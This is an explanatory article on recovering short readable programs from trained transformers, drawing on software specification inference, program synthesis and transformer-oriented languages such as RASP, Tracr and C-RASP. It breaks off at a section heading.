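# Inferring programs that describe what a transformer does

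## Background: transformers, programs and the attempt to read one as the other

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces a prediction, usually of the next symbol. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The procedure a transformer follows comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The resulting file of weights has no variable names, comments or explanation of what any part is for.

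Program inference starts from a trained network (the target model) and looks for a short, readable program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Many of its methods come from software engineering, where people have long faced a similar problem with code whose documentation is missing or wrong. Such a program often exists for small networks trained on tidy formal tasks, but probably not for a whole language model, though it may for parts of one.

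### One string through a transformer

Suppose someone has trained a small transformer to name the most frequent character in a string, and gives it "banana".

The input first becomes a list of tokens, the units that the network handles. In a toy model like this one each character is a token, and two special markers show where the string starts and ends, which makes eight tokens in all. The model has to answer at the end marker. (Language models mostly use word fragments instead. In the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, examined, "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, while "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph".)

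A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and a second table supplies a vector for each position. Their sum is the starting value at position $i$:

$$x_i = E_{w_i} + P_i$$

where $w_i$ is the token at that position. From here on, every position carries one running vector, the residual stream. Each later part of the network computes something from the stream and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between the parts. It has hundreds of dimensions in small language models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

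Attention heads move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average:

$$s_{ij} = (Qx_i)^\top (Kx_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V x_j$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine which positions the head reads from, and $V$ determines what it carries over. A very simple head is useful in the "banana" model. If $Q$ is zero, every score is zero, and at the end marker each of the eight tokens gets weight 1/8. The head's output is then a blend of three parts "a", two parts "n", one part "b" and one part for each marker, which gives the count of each token as a fraction of the total.

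An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the heads. It is a small network that acts on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (each of these units is called a neuron), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. A model can use its MLPs to apply a threshold or a lookup. Counting letters requires neither, but in a model that checks brackets, a head can supply the shares of opening and closing brackets, and the MLP can test whether they are equal.

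A transformer may repeat this pair of steps many times; GPT-3 has 96 layers. Most transformers also rescale each vector before a head or MLP uses it (layer normalisation). A final matrix converts the stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. If that matrix scores each character in proportion to its share of the blend, the prediction is "a", which has the largest share, 3/8.

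### Why the weights are hard to read

This account was easy because it started from the answer, but nothing in the trained model is labelled "tally". In the usual GPT-2 layout, a single layer with a 256-dimensional stream has about 790,000 weights, and inspecting them directly doesn't help much, for at least two reasons.

A single neuron, or a single coordinate of the stream, often does not stand for one property of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron.

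*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect on purpose. The paper trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) filtering the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

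Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also has a component of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. Its component along each of the two far corners is about −0.81, which a ReLU removes. The remaining 0.31 is interference, which is tolerable as long as two features are seldom active together. Spaces of many dimensions can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

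It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, treats superposition as a hypothesis that may turn out to be useful but not fundamentally right. The review is firmer on the underlying observation that neurons respond to several unrelated things, and it reports the same of attention heads. Small models can have the same problem. One of the string-copying models trained for *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) has an alphabet of 150 symbols and a stream of 64 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

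The other obstacle is that many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known ways of changing a network's weights without changing its function. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the MLP's output, so a layer with 1,024 neurons has 1,024! equivalent orderings. Inside an attention head, only the product $Q^\top K$ affects the scores, so multiplying $Q$ by any invertible matrix and making the compensating change to $K$ leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

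The residual stream has a similar freedom: rotating it, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the outputs unchanged. *ARO* (2026) shows that for this to hold exactly in transformers that use a common form of normalisation, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. The amount of freedom depends on the design. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary position encodings, a popular way of representing each token's position, leave far fewer equivalent weight settings than the older sinusoidal kind. But no common design removes the freedom altogether, and an individual weight has no meaning apart from the weights around it.

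Rewriting a network in terms that have a meaning, such as the effect of one token on the score of another, doesn't by itself make it readable. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues rewrote transformers with one layer of attention and no MLPs this way. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has around 2.5 billion entries. Every entry is interpretable, but nobody could keep the whole table in mind. So a readable program has to be short as well as correct, and most of the difficulty is in making it both.

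### What interpretability research is after

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled binary back into source code. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The goals they list include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour, and extracting knowledge that people lack. They divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Testing matters because networks often solve problems in ways that people would not guess. One small transformer, trained on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, used Fourier transforms,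 which researchers understood only in retrospect.

This research most often produces a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices to produce a given behaviour. Researchers typically find one by disabling parts of the network and keeping the ones that change the behaviour when disabled. A circuit shows which parts matter and how they connect, but it is not yet a procedure that one could run on a string of any length.

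The idea of extracting a procedure from a neural network is older than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, which it updates with each token. Everything it retains about earlier tokens has to fit into that state. This makes it similar to a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) notes that work on extracting automata and rules from neural networks has largely dealt with recurrent ones. Each position in a transformer can look back at all the earlier ones instead of relying on a single state, so a program that describes a transformer needs operations for looking back.

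### The question in one case

The model described earlier outputs the most frequent character. A person asked to write a program for this task would write one that counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the largest count. Could an automatic procedure recover that program from the trained network without being given it?

Huang and colleagues trained one model with a single layer and another with four, both on strings of at most 50 tokens. They translated each into a dialect of RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The literal translations ran to 56 lines for the smaller model and 16,201,616 for the larger. An automatic procedure then shrank both programs to three lines by removing whatever made little difference to the output. The resulting program is the counting rule. It averages uniformly over all the tokens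 so far to get each character's share, uses the shares unchanged as scores, and turns the scores into a prediction.

They also trained ten copies of the one-layer model that differed only in their random starting point. After pruning, the copies had seven different wiring graphs, but all gave the same program. This is probably the best argument for wanting programs, at least on a task this simple, because the program stays the same while details that don't matter, such as which head does the averaging, vary between copies.

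"Without being told" needs qualification. Nobody gave the procedure the counting rule, but its language has averaging over positions built in, and people wrote the library of simple operations that it tries to substitute for learned ones. The procedure can easily find a rule that is short in this language, but it might miss one that is long in it, even if that rule is short in some other language.

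Describing the model also differs from describing the task. On strings of 101 to 150 tokens, the one-layer model gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, so a program that always counts correctly must disagree with it on the remaining 1.6%. Huang and colleagues' criterion allows this disagreement, since they accept a program if it gives the same response as the target model on at least 90% of inputs. The flawless program is better for learning what the task requires, but it leaves out the model's errors, which may be the interesting part for someone who wants to know where the model will fail. Friedman and colleagues trained specially restricted transformers on a harder related task, listing the characters of a string in order of frequency. The best got 75.69% right, so an accurate program for that network would often have to get the task wrong.

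Behavioural match, or agreement in outputs, does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, or agreement in steps. For example, a program can find the most frequent character in a string by counting each character, or by sorting the string and looking for the longest run of equal letters. Apart from ties, both methods give the same answer on every string, so evidence of which one the network uses has to come from inside the network rather than from comparing outputs.

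### Three scopes of description

In the counting example, the program describes everything a small network does on every string over its alphabet up to some length, and could in principle replace the network. Most of the clear successes also describe whole small models. For these models, inputs are easy to generate in bulk, the correct behaviour is exactly defined, and the network does nothing else that could interfere with the analysis.

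A more ambitious aim is to describe one task performed by a large model. A language model can also say which letter is most frequent in a word, but it does thousands of other things with the same weights, and it may receive "banana" as one or two tokens rather than six letters. Whoever describes the task has to specify which inputs belong to it, and the program describes the model's behavior only on those inputs. Huang and colleagues doubt that any simple program captures a whole language model, because its training data are so varied, but they think it plausible that such models contain short programs for individual tasks. Their main evidence is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Researchers have found induction heads in real language models, and the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from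 a small copying model does the same thing. They did not test the idea on language models.

One can also describe a single component of a large model, such as one head or one neuron. For a head, the description may have to match the attention pattern, meaning which positions the head reads from on a given text, rather than the predicted token. A line of code could nearly describe some heads. In one of the one-layer models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared mainly to copy tokens, and the one-layer models also tended to have a few heads that read from a fixed relative position, such as the token just before. Other heads do several unrelated jobs, so a short description may fit only the texts on which someone checked it. Sharkey and colleagues would also like a description to cover both what activates a component and what its output affects. An attention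 pattern covers only the first, so a program could predict it exactly without describing how the rest of the network uses the information.

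## What is borrowed from software verification and program synthesis

Programmers seldom write down exactly what their code should do, because doing so takes a lot of work. *AI for Program Verification* (Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2025) reports that the first version of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, took about 20 person-years and more than 200,000 lines of proof script. For CompCert, a verified compiler, the specification was eight times the size of the code. Software engineers have therefore built many tools that recover specifications from existing programs, and work on transformers borrows from these tools.

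### Specifications, implementations and intent

A specification states precisely what a system does or must do, without saying how. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that at a research seminar in September 2025, some participants reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would have applied it to nearly any software artefact, including code. The narrower sense is more useful here, because if code counted as a specification, a network's weights would already specify the network and there would be nothing left to infer.

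A specification often has two parts. The precondition is a condition on the inputs, and the postcondition is a condition that the outputs must meet whenever the precondition held. The standard notation is the Hoare triple:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

The Hoare triple $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that if the code $C$ starts in a state that satisfies $P$, then every run that finishes ends in a state that satisfies $Q$. For a program that finds the most frequent character in a string, $P$ could be "the string is not empty" and $Q$ could be "no character occurs more often than the output". This triple doesn't constrain what the program does on an empty string.

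An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a certain point in the code. If the program reads the string one character at a time and keeps a tally for each letter, one invariant is that the tallies add up to the number of characters read so far. Invariants depend more on the implementation than $P$ and $Q$ do, since a program that sorts the string first could satisfy the same triple without keeping any tallies.

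A specification can also differ from what its author wanted. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows this with a sorting function and the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] is acceptable. If every output element must also come from the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] is still acceptable, and if every input element must also appear in the output, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] is. To match what people mean by sorting, the specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

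An inferred specification describes what the system does, including its faults. *Specify What?* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2024) points out that a symbolic tool given a buggy program will produce some odd specification that the program satisfies. Language models often don't do this. Granberry and colleagues planted errors in eight C programs and asked GPT-4 for specifications. One program tests whether three lengths $i$, $j$ and $k$ fail to form a triangle, which happens when two of them add up to no more than the third. The planted typo changed $j+k \le i$ to $i+k \le i$, so the program treats lengths of 5, 1 and 1 as a triangle. GPT-4 still wrote the specification of the correct test.

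This is very useful for finding bugs, because a mismatch between the code and the specification can reveal a typo. It is a problem when describing a trained network, because the description may leave out the network's own errors.

### Inferring a specification from recorded runs

The simplest way to infer a specification is to run the program many times and look for patterns. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a well-known tool that does this. Daikon records the values of a program's variables at the start and end of each procedure and tests 75 kinds of property against the record, such as "$x$ is constant", "$x \le y$" or "this list is sorted". It reports the properties that held every time, except those that could easily have held by chance.

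One example is a stack of limited size, stored in an array, with a variable that holds the position of the top item. Daikon found that this position is never below −1 (which means the stack is empty) and never beyond the end of the array. Both are real properties of the code. It also reported that no item on the stack is ever null, which was true only because the test suite never put a null item on the stack.

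Daikon's output describes both the program and the test inputs. The same is true of any program inferred from a transformer's outputs. If every test string has at most 50 characters, a model that counts all the letters gives the same test outputs as one that counts them only up to position 50.

Language models can make this mistake too. Granberry and colleagues gave GPT-4 code along with the results of automatically generated tests. One function with two arguments had only two tests, with inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). GPT-4 added a precondition that both arguments must be 0 or 1, although nothing in the code seems to require it.

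Ernst and colleagues call their results "likely invariants" for this reason, and suggest giving them to a tool that can prove them. When they tried this with a checker for Java programs, it proved over 95% of the properties that Daikon proposed, and these included over 90% of the properties needed to verify the programs. Guessing properties from runs and then proving them works well when a prover is available.

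Specification mining applies the same idea to the order of events. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, recorded the calls that programs made to a library and summarised them as a state machine, a diagram whose arrows show which call may follow which. A server, for example, has to create a socket (its end of a network connection), prepare it, accept connections, read and write, and close everything. In their example program, one rarely used path has a bug and exits without closing the socket. To infer correct behaviour despite such bugs, their miner records how often each arrow occurs and deletes the rare ones, assuming that common behaviour is correct. Someone describing a trained network would usually want to keep the rare arrows, because the aim is to describe what the network does rather than what it should do.

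No amount of observation fully determines the rule. Ammons and colleagues cite a theorem by E Mark Gold, which implies that no method can identify every regular language (a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises) from examples of its members alone. The intuition is that any finite list of examples from an infinite language also fits a finite language, and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. Examples of strings outside the language help, and a network that accepts and rejects strings can supply both kinds. But generalising from examples remains unsound, and Gabel and Su note in *Testing Mined Specifications* that existing tools commonly infer false specifications.

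### Inferring a specification from the code

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it isn't limited to the inputs someone tried. Ramanathan, Grama and Jagannathan, in *Static Specification Inference Using Predicate Mining*, use it to find the preconditions that must hold whenever a program calls a given procedure. Many static tools replace exact values with approximations, such as ranges. If $x$ lies between 1 and 10, then $3x$ lies between 3 and 30, and the tool can carry these ranges through the program without choosing a particular $x$.

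Granberry and colleagues used EVA, an analyser that approximates the possible values of variables to find runtime errors. In one program, a line doubles a number $x$, and EVA warned that the result might not fit into a 32-bit integer. GPT-4 turned the warning into a precondition that limits $x$ to half the range of an integer. On other programs, the warnings led GPT-4 to focus less on the program's purpose. For instance, it recognised a triangle classifier but wrote mostly about overflow.

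Verifiers usually check large programs one function at a time. Each function has its own precondition and postcondition. When a function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's conditions and doesn't look at its code again.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) has language models do this in plain English. Its system, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs. It begins with functions that call no others and has a language model summarise each one, e.g. "p must not have been previously freed". It then moves up to the functions that call these, giving the model the summaries already made. When functions call each other in a circle, NLForge summarises them repeatedly until the summaries stop changing or it reaches a limit. In a final pass, the model checks each function, assuming the function's own preconditions hold.

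Li and Song compared this with showing the model the whole program at once. Across three models, missed errors fell from 301 to 216, but false alarms rose from 863 to 948. Missed errors fell from 218 to 97 for a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B but rose from 65 to 113 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One likely reason is that mistakes propagate. If a summary leaves out a condition, every function that relies on that summary inherits the omission. The same problem is likely when someone describes a transformer one head at a time and then combines the descriptions.

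### Finding a program from examples

Program synthesis goes further than specification inference because it has to produce a program that runs. In programming by example, the synthesiser is given only a set of inputs with their outputs. In Solar-Lezama's example, a user wants the factorial function and provides one case, $f(6) = 720$. The factorial function fits, but so do $120n$ and $n + 714$. The synthesiser has to find a program that matches the examples, and that program may still not be the one the user wanted.

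Restricting the language helps with both. Solar-Lezama defines a tiny language for lists, with sorting, joining, sublists, recursion and little else. If the only example turns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8] into [8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], the shortest matching program in this language reverses any list. In Python, infinitely many programs would match. The restriction replaces many of the examples that would otherwise be needed to identify the right program, provided that the language can express it.

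In programming by demonstration, the user also shows how to get the answer, e.g. $6 \times (5 \times (4 \times \dots))$. The extra steps rule out $120n$. A network's internal activations are a little like such a demonstration, although in a notation that nobody can read directly, so methods that use them have more information than methods that use only the network's outputs.

### The counterexample loop

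Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which Solar-Lezama and several colleagues introduced in 2006 and named in 2008, lets a synthesiser add new examples to its starting set as it runs. Let $f$ be the system to describe, and let $E$ be a set of inputs with their correct outputs.

1. Propose a program $p$ that is right on every example in $E$.
2. Check it by looking for a counterexample, an input $x$ with $p(x) \neq f(x)$.
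3. If there is one, add $x$ and $f(x)$ to $E$ and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop and return $p$.

A counterexample eliminates the proposed program and every other program that is wrong on the same input, so the loop can search a huge space of programs with few examples.

Suppose a black box accepts the string "aab" and rejects "bba". The rules "starts with a" and "has more a's than b's" both fit these results. Separating them requires a string on which they disagree, such as "abb", which starts with an "a" but has more b's than a's. If the black box rejects "abb", that rules out "starts with a". It also rules out "ends with b", which fit the first two results but had not yet been proposed.

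| Rule | aab | bba | abb | aabb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Ends with b | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| At least two a's | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| More a's than b's | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| **Black box** | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The query "abb" does not rule out "at least two a's", but a further query, "aabb", does. That leaves only one of the four rules, "more a's than b's". But "more a's than b's, in strings of up to 1,000 characters" would also have passed every test.

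Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, sort such methods by the questions that the learner can ask. A membership query asks for the answer on one input. A counterexample query submits a whole program and asks for an input on which it is wrong, but if none comes back, the program may still be wrong. A correctness query is stronger, because it returns either a counterexample or a guarantee that the program is right. (The L* algorithm, which learns finite automata, uses membership queries and a form of correctness query.)

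The "abb" step used a distinguishing-input query, which looks for a second program that fits all the examples so far and an input on which the two programs differ. This search involves only the candidate programs, and the black box only has to classify the resulting string, so the method works even when nobody can analyse the box.

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) used this approach on deliberately obfuscated malware, rebuilding short, loop-free programs from a library of simple components. This is probably the closest precedent in software for describing a trained network, since in both cases the original can be run freely but not read. It is a limited precedent, though, because those programs were small and somebody had written them for a purpose.

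The loop always finishes if there are finitely many candidate programs and each query provides new information, but Jha and Seshia show that it may never finish if there are infinitely many candidates. Solar-Lezama gives a small example in which the task is to choose a constant $c$ so that $x \neq y + c$ for all integers $x$ and $y$. No such constant exists, but for any finite set of pairs there is one that works, so the loop can keep proposing new constants. The loop works best when wrong programs fail on many inputs, and badly when each fails on only a few rare ones.

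### What changes when the system is a trained network

Cadar and Roychoudhury use "specification inference" for ordinary software, where they hope language-model agents will infer the intended preconditions and postconditions of every function. For transformers, the term is not the established name of any one method. Huang and colleagues call their work decompiling. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) proposes programs for single attention heads and keeps the ones that best match the heads' recorded behaviour. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) takes its vocabulary from both software verification and program synthesis. Each approach to transformers uses some of these fields' tools, several of which need changes first.

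A network has no source code in the usual sense and no function boundaries. Static analysis can still work on the weights, which are an exact description of the computation, but there are no named variables for an invariant to mention. Heads and layers provide some boundaries, though nobody designed each head to do a single job. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead describes internal conditions as patterns of neurons that are on or off. If $F$ is the network, $\sigma$ is such a pattern and $P$ is a property of the output, the aim is to establish

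$$\forall X:\ \sigma(X) \Rightarrow P(F(X))$$

A pattern of neuron activations can serve as a precondition, meaning that whenever an input produces the pattern, the output has a given property. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that extracts these rules from feed-forward networks and applies them to monitoring and repair, among other things. A rule about particular neurons can be exact and provable, but it is still much harder for a person to follow than a readable program.

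A transformer outputs graded scores, so it isn't obvious when a difference makes an input a counterexample. If the model gives "a" a probability of 51% and "b" 49%, a program that outputs "b" gets the top choice wrong, but not by much. Researchers can compare only the top choice, set a tolerance, or rank programs by how closely they match the model. All of these depart from the exact agreement that Jha and Seshia regard as typical of formal synthesis. The choice of criterion also affects which program is selected, since a shorter program may be acceptable under a loose criterion but not a strict one.

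A trained network also has no author whose intent could settle doubtful cases. Cadar and Roychoudhury propose that agents consult documentation and developers' discussions, but a trained network has neither for its internal workings. Training optimises a network on data and produces no formal specification, which Chechik and colleagues' report calls the "missing spec" problem. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) uses existing algorithms for the same job as a substitute, and requires the network's output to match at least one of them on the inputs of interest. This sets a standard for the network's output but does not describe what the network actually does.

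A small transformer, on the other hand, can classify as many query strings as needed, including strange ones that would never appear in its training data. In software, answers sometimes come from a human user, who tires quickly. GPT-4's trouble with two test cases is therefore easy to avoid here, at least for small models, and it makes sense to choose queries that separate the remaining candidates instead of sampling at random.

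The most serious change is that there is generally no exact way to check whether a program and a network are equivalent. CEGIS often relies on a solver that reasons about the code and either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia, 2021) extends synthesis to cases where part of the system is a black box that can only be queried. This makes it possible to work on such problems, but answers on individual inputs don't prove a claim about all inputs.

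When strings are very short, one can test them all. A two-letter alphabet gives about two million strings of up to 20 characters, but there are more than $10^{70}$ strings of 50 characters over 26 letters. Proofs can sometimes cover inputs that testing can't reach, but *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* warns that they may not be feasible for large networks, and Chechik and colleagues' report lists the verification of a realistic language model as an open challenge. Even a successful proof would usually concern only inputs and outputs because, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, the properties in this field do not cover how the network arrives at its answer.

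In practice, step 2 of the loop usually ends with "no counterexample found", and the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines the restricted transformers of Friedman and colleagues, which convert directly into Python code, and checks the resulting programs against their intended tasks. It reports counterexamples for programs that had scored perfectly on sampled tests. One program correctly counts seven occurrences of a character but can't output the answer, because 7 is not among its output labels. A person reading the code could spot this error, which a random sample of strings may never reveal.

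## The languages in which the programs are written

A counterexample loop can only propose programs that its language can express. If the language can test only the first and last letters of a string, the loop will never find a program that describes a network that accepts strings with more a's than b's. Adding operations solves this but makes the search harder. With 20 operations available at each step, there are about 3 million sequences of five operations and more than $10^{41}$ sequences of 32.

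A rich language can also lead to unreadable programs. If programs may contain arbitrary matrices, every transformer has an exact program, but that program is hardly easier to read than the weights. Researchers have therefore designed small languages for transformers, in which each operation is close to something that an attention head or an MLP can do.

### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which is meant to serve as a computational model for transformers, as finite automata do for recurrent networks. Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence as long as the input. A program starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions numbered from 0.

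The operation `select` compares every pair of positions. It takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a test $p$, and produces a table of true and false values (1 and 0):

$$S_{ij} = p(k_j, q_i)$$

The operation `aggregate` then averages a sequence $v$ over the positions selected in each row:

$$\text{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

If a row selects only one position, `aggregate` copies its value unchanged, so the operation can move letters as well as numbers. If a row selects none, the result is a default value such as 0. Element-wise operations work on each position separately, for example by adding 1 or testing whether two values are equal. Each operation has a counterpart in the network:

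| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | Token and position embeddings |
| Element-wise operations | MLP |
| `select` | A head's attention pattern |
| `aggregate` | The weighted average that the head computes |
| `selector_width` (counts the selected positions in each row) | One or two heads, plus an MLP |

Two lines of RASP reverse a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
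reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", `indices` is [0, 1, 2] and `length - indices - 1` is [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 therefore selects position 2 and copies "y", position 1 selects itself and copies "e", and position 2 copies "h". The output is "yeh". (This requires a transformer whose heads can read from later positions too. For models that can't, such as most language models, a causal version of RASP only allows $j \le i$.)

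The program also has to compute `length`. It averages, over all positions, a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, then takes the inverse. For "hey" the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. Reversal therefore needs two layers with one attention head each, the first to find the length and the second to move the letters.

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of this size to reverse strings, and the best reached 99.99% accuracy. With only one layer, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. The trained head in the second layer had the same attention pattern as `flip`. The head in the first layer gave more weight to the last position instead of weighting all positions equally, so the network apparently computed the length in some other way. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but one-layer transformers averaged 99.0% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each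 symbol of a small alphabet occurs. A RASP program shows that a network of a certain size can do a task, but a trained network may do it differently.

RASP is also somewhat idealised. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, point out that its heads ignore unselected positions, whereas real attention gives every position some weight. RASP also allows any test inside `select` and any computable function as an element-wise operation. Some short RASP programs may therefore be hard for a real transformer to carry out.

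### Compiling programs into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. It proceeds in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and how they depend on each other.
2. Work out which values each variable could take.
3. Turn each element-wise operation into an MLP, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head.
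4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the running fraction.

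Researchers mainly use compiled models to test interpretability tools. An explanation of an ordinary trained network is hard to judge because nobody knows the correct one. For a compiled model, the correct explanation is the source program, so a researcher can run a tool on the weights and compare its output with the program.

A tool that fails this test probably won't work on trained networks, but passing is weaker evidence that it will. Compiled models have no layer normalisation, and they have no superposition because every variable has its own directions. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions while the other weights stayed fixed. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. Researchers can use these models as a harder test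 and still know the intended program.

RASP has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops by compiling programs into transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. One of its programs computes the parity of a sequence, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. At the start, each position stores its own input as its parity, and only the first position is marked as done. Each time the layer is applied, every position that isn't done checks whether its left neighbour is. If so, it combines the two parities (equal values give 0, different values give 1) and is marked as done.

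| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last value is 0, so the number of 1s is even. A sequence of $N$ symbols takes $N - 1$ layers.

ALTA also makes some models much smaller. Tracr turns a function of several variables into a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. If six variables each hold one of 26 letters, a table for checking whether they spell a word on a list has about 309 million entries. ALTA needs only one rule for each word on the list. However, ALTA has limited support for arithmetic on real numbers and cannot describe a model that outputs probabilities.

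Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Shaw and colleagues tried training transformers on the intermediate steps of ALTA programs as well as the final answers. This was sometimes enough for a model to learn the algorithm, but in other cases the model still failed, for example because of how it represented positions.

### C-RASP and the bracket program

Yang and Chiang designed C-RASP (Counting RASP) to stay within what real transformers can do. It replaces `select` and `aggregate` with counting. A program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position:

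- A Boolean rule is true or false. It can test which letter is at the position, combine earlier rules with "and" or "not", or compare two counts.
- A counting rule is a whole number. It can count the positions so far at which a Boolean rule is true, add or subtract counts, or choose between two counts.

The program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the last position.

Counting suits transformers because a head that attends equally to all positions, like the one in the "banana" model, computes a count divided by the number of positions. Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, for inputs of any length. Tracr, by contrast, needs a maximum input length and approximates some operations.

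One of their examples checks whether brackets balance. This table shows its rules on the string "[]]":

| Rule | Position 1: [ | Position 2: ] | Position 3: ] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens: number of [ so far | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes: number of ] so far | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Violation: opens < closes | false | false | true |
| Number of violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched: no violations so far | true | true | false |
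| Balanced: opens = closes | false | true | false |
| **Accept: matched and balanced** | false | true | false |

The last value is false, so the program rejects "[]]", although it would accept "[]". It needs to count violations because strings such as "][" have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets even though the first bracket closes nothing.

Because C-RASP has exact rules, software can check its programs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, turning each count into a running total. An existing model checker can then try to prove that two programs accept the same strings, and if they don't, it can return a string on which they differ. One experiment on the bracket language alternated between searching for smaller programs and checking them, and the checking took about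 42 seconds in total over 21 rounds. The model checker gives the counterexample loop an exact check, which the loop lacks when it works on a network, but this check can only compare one program with another.

### What C-RASP cannot express

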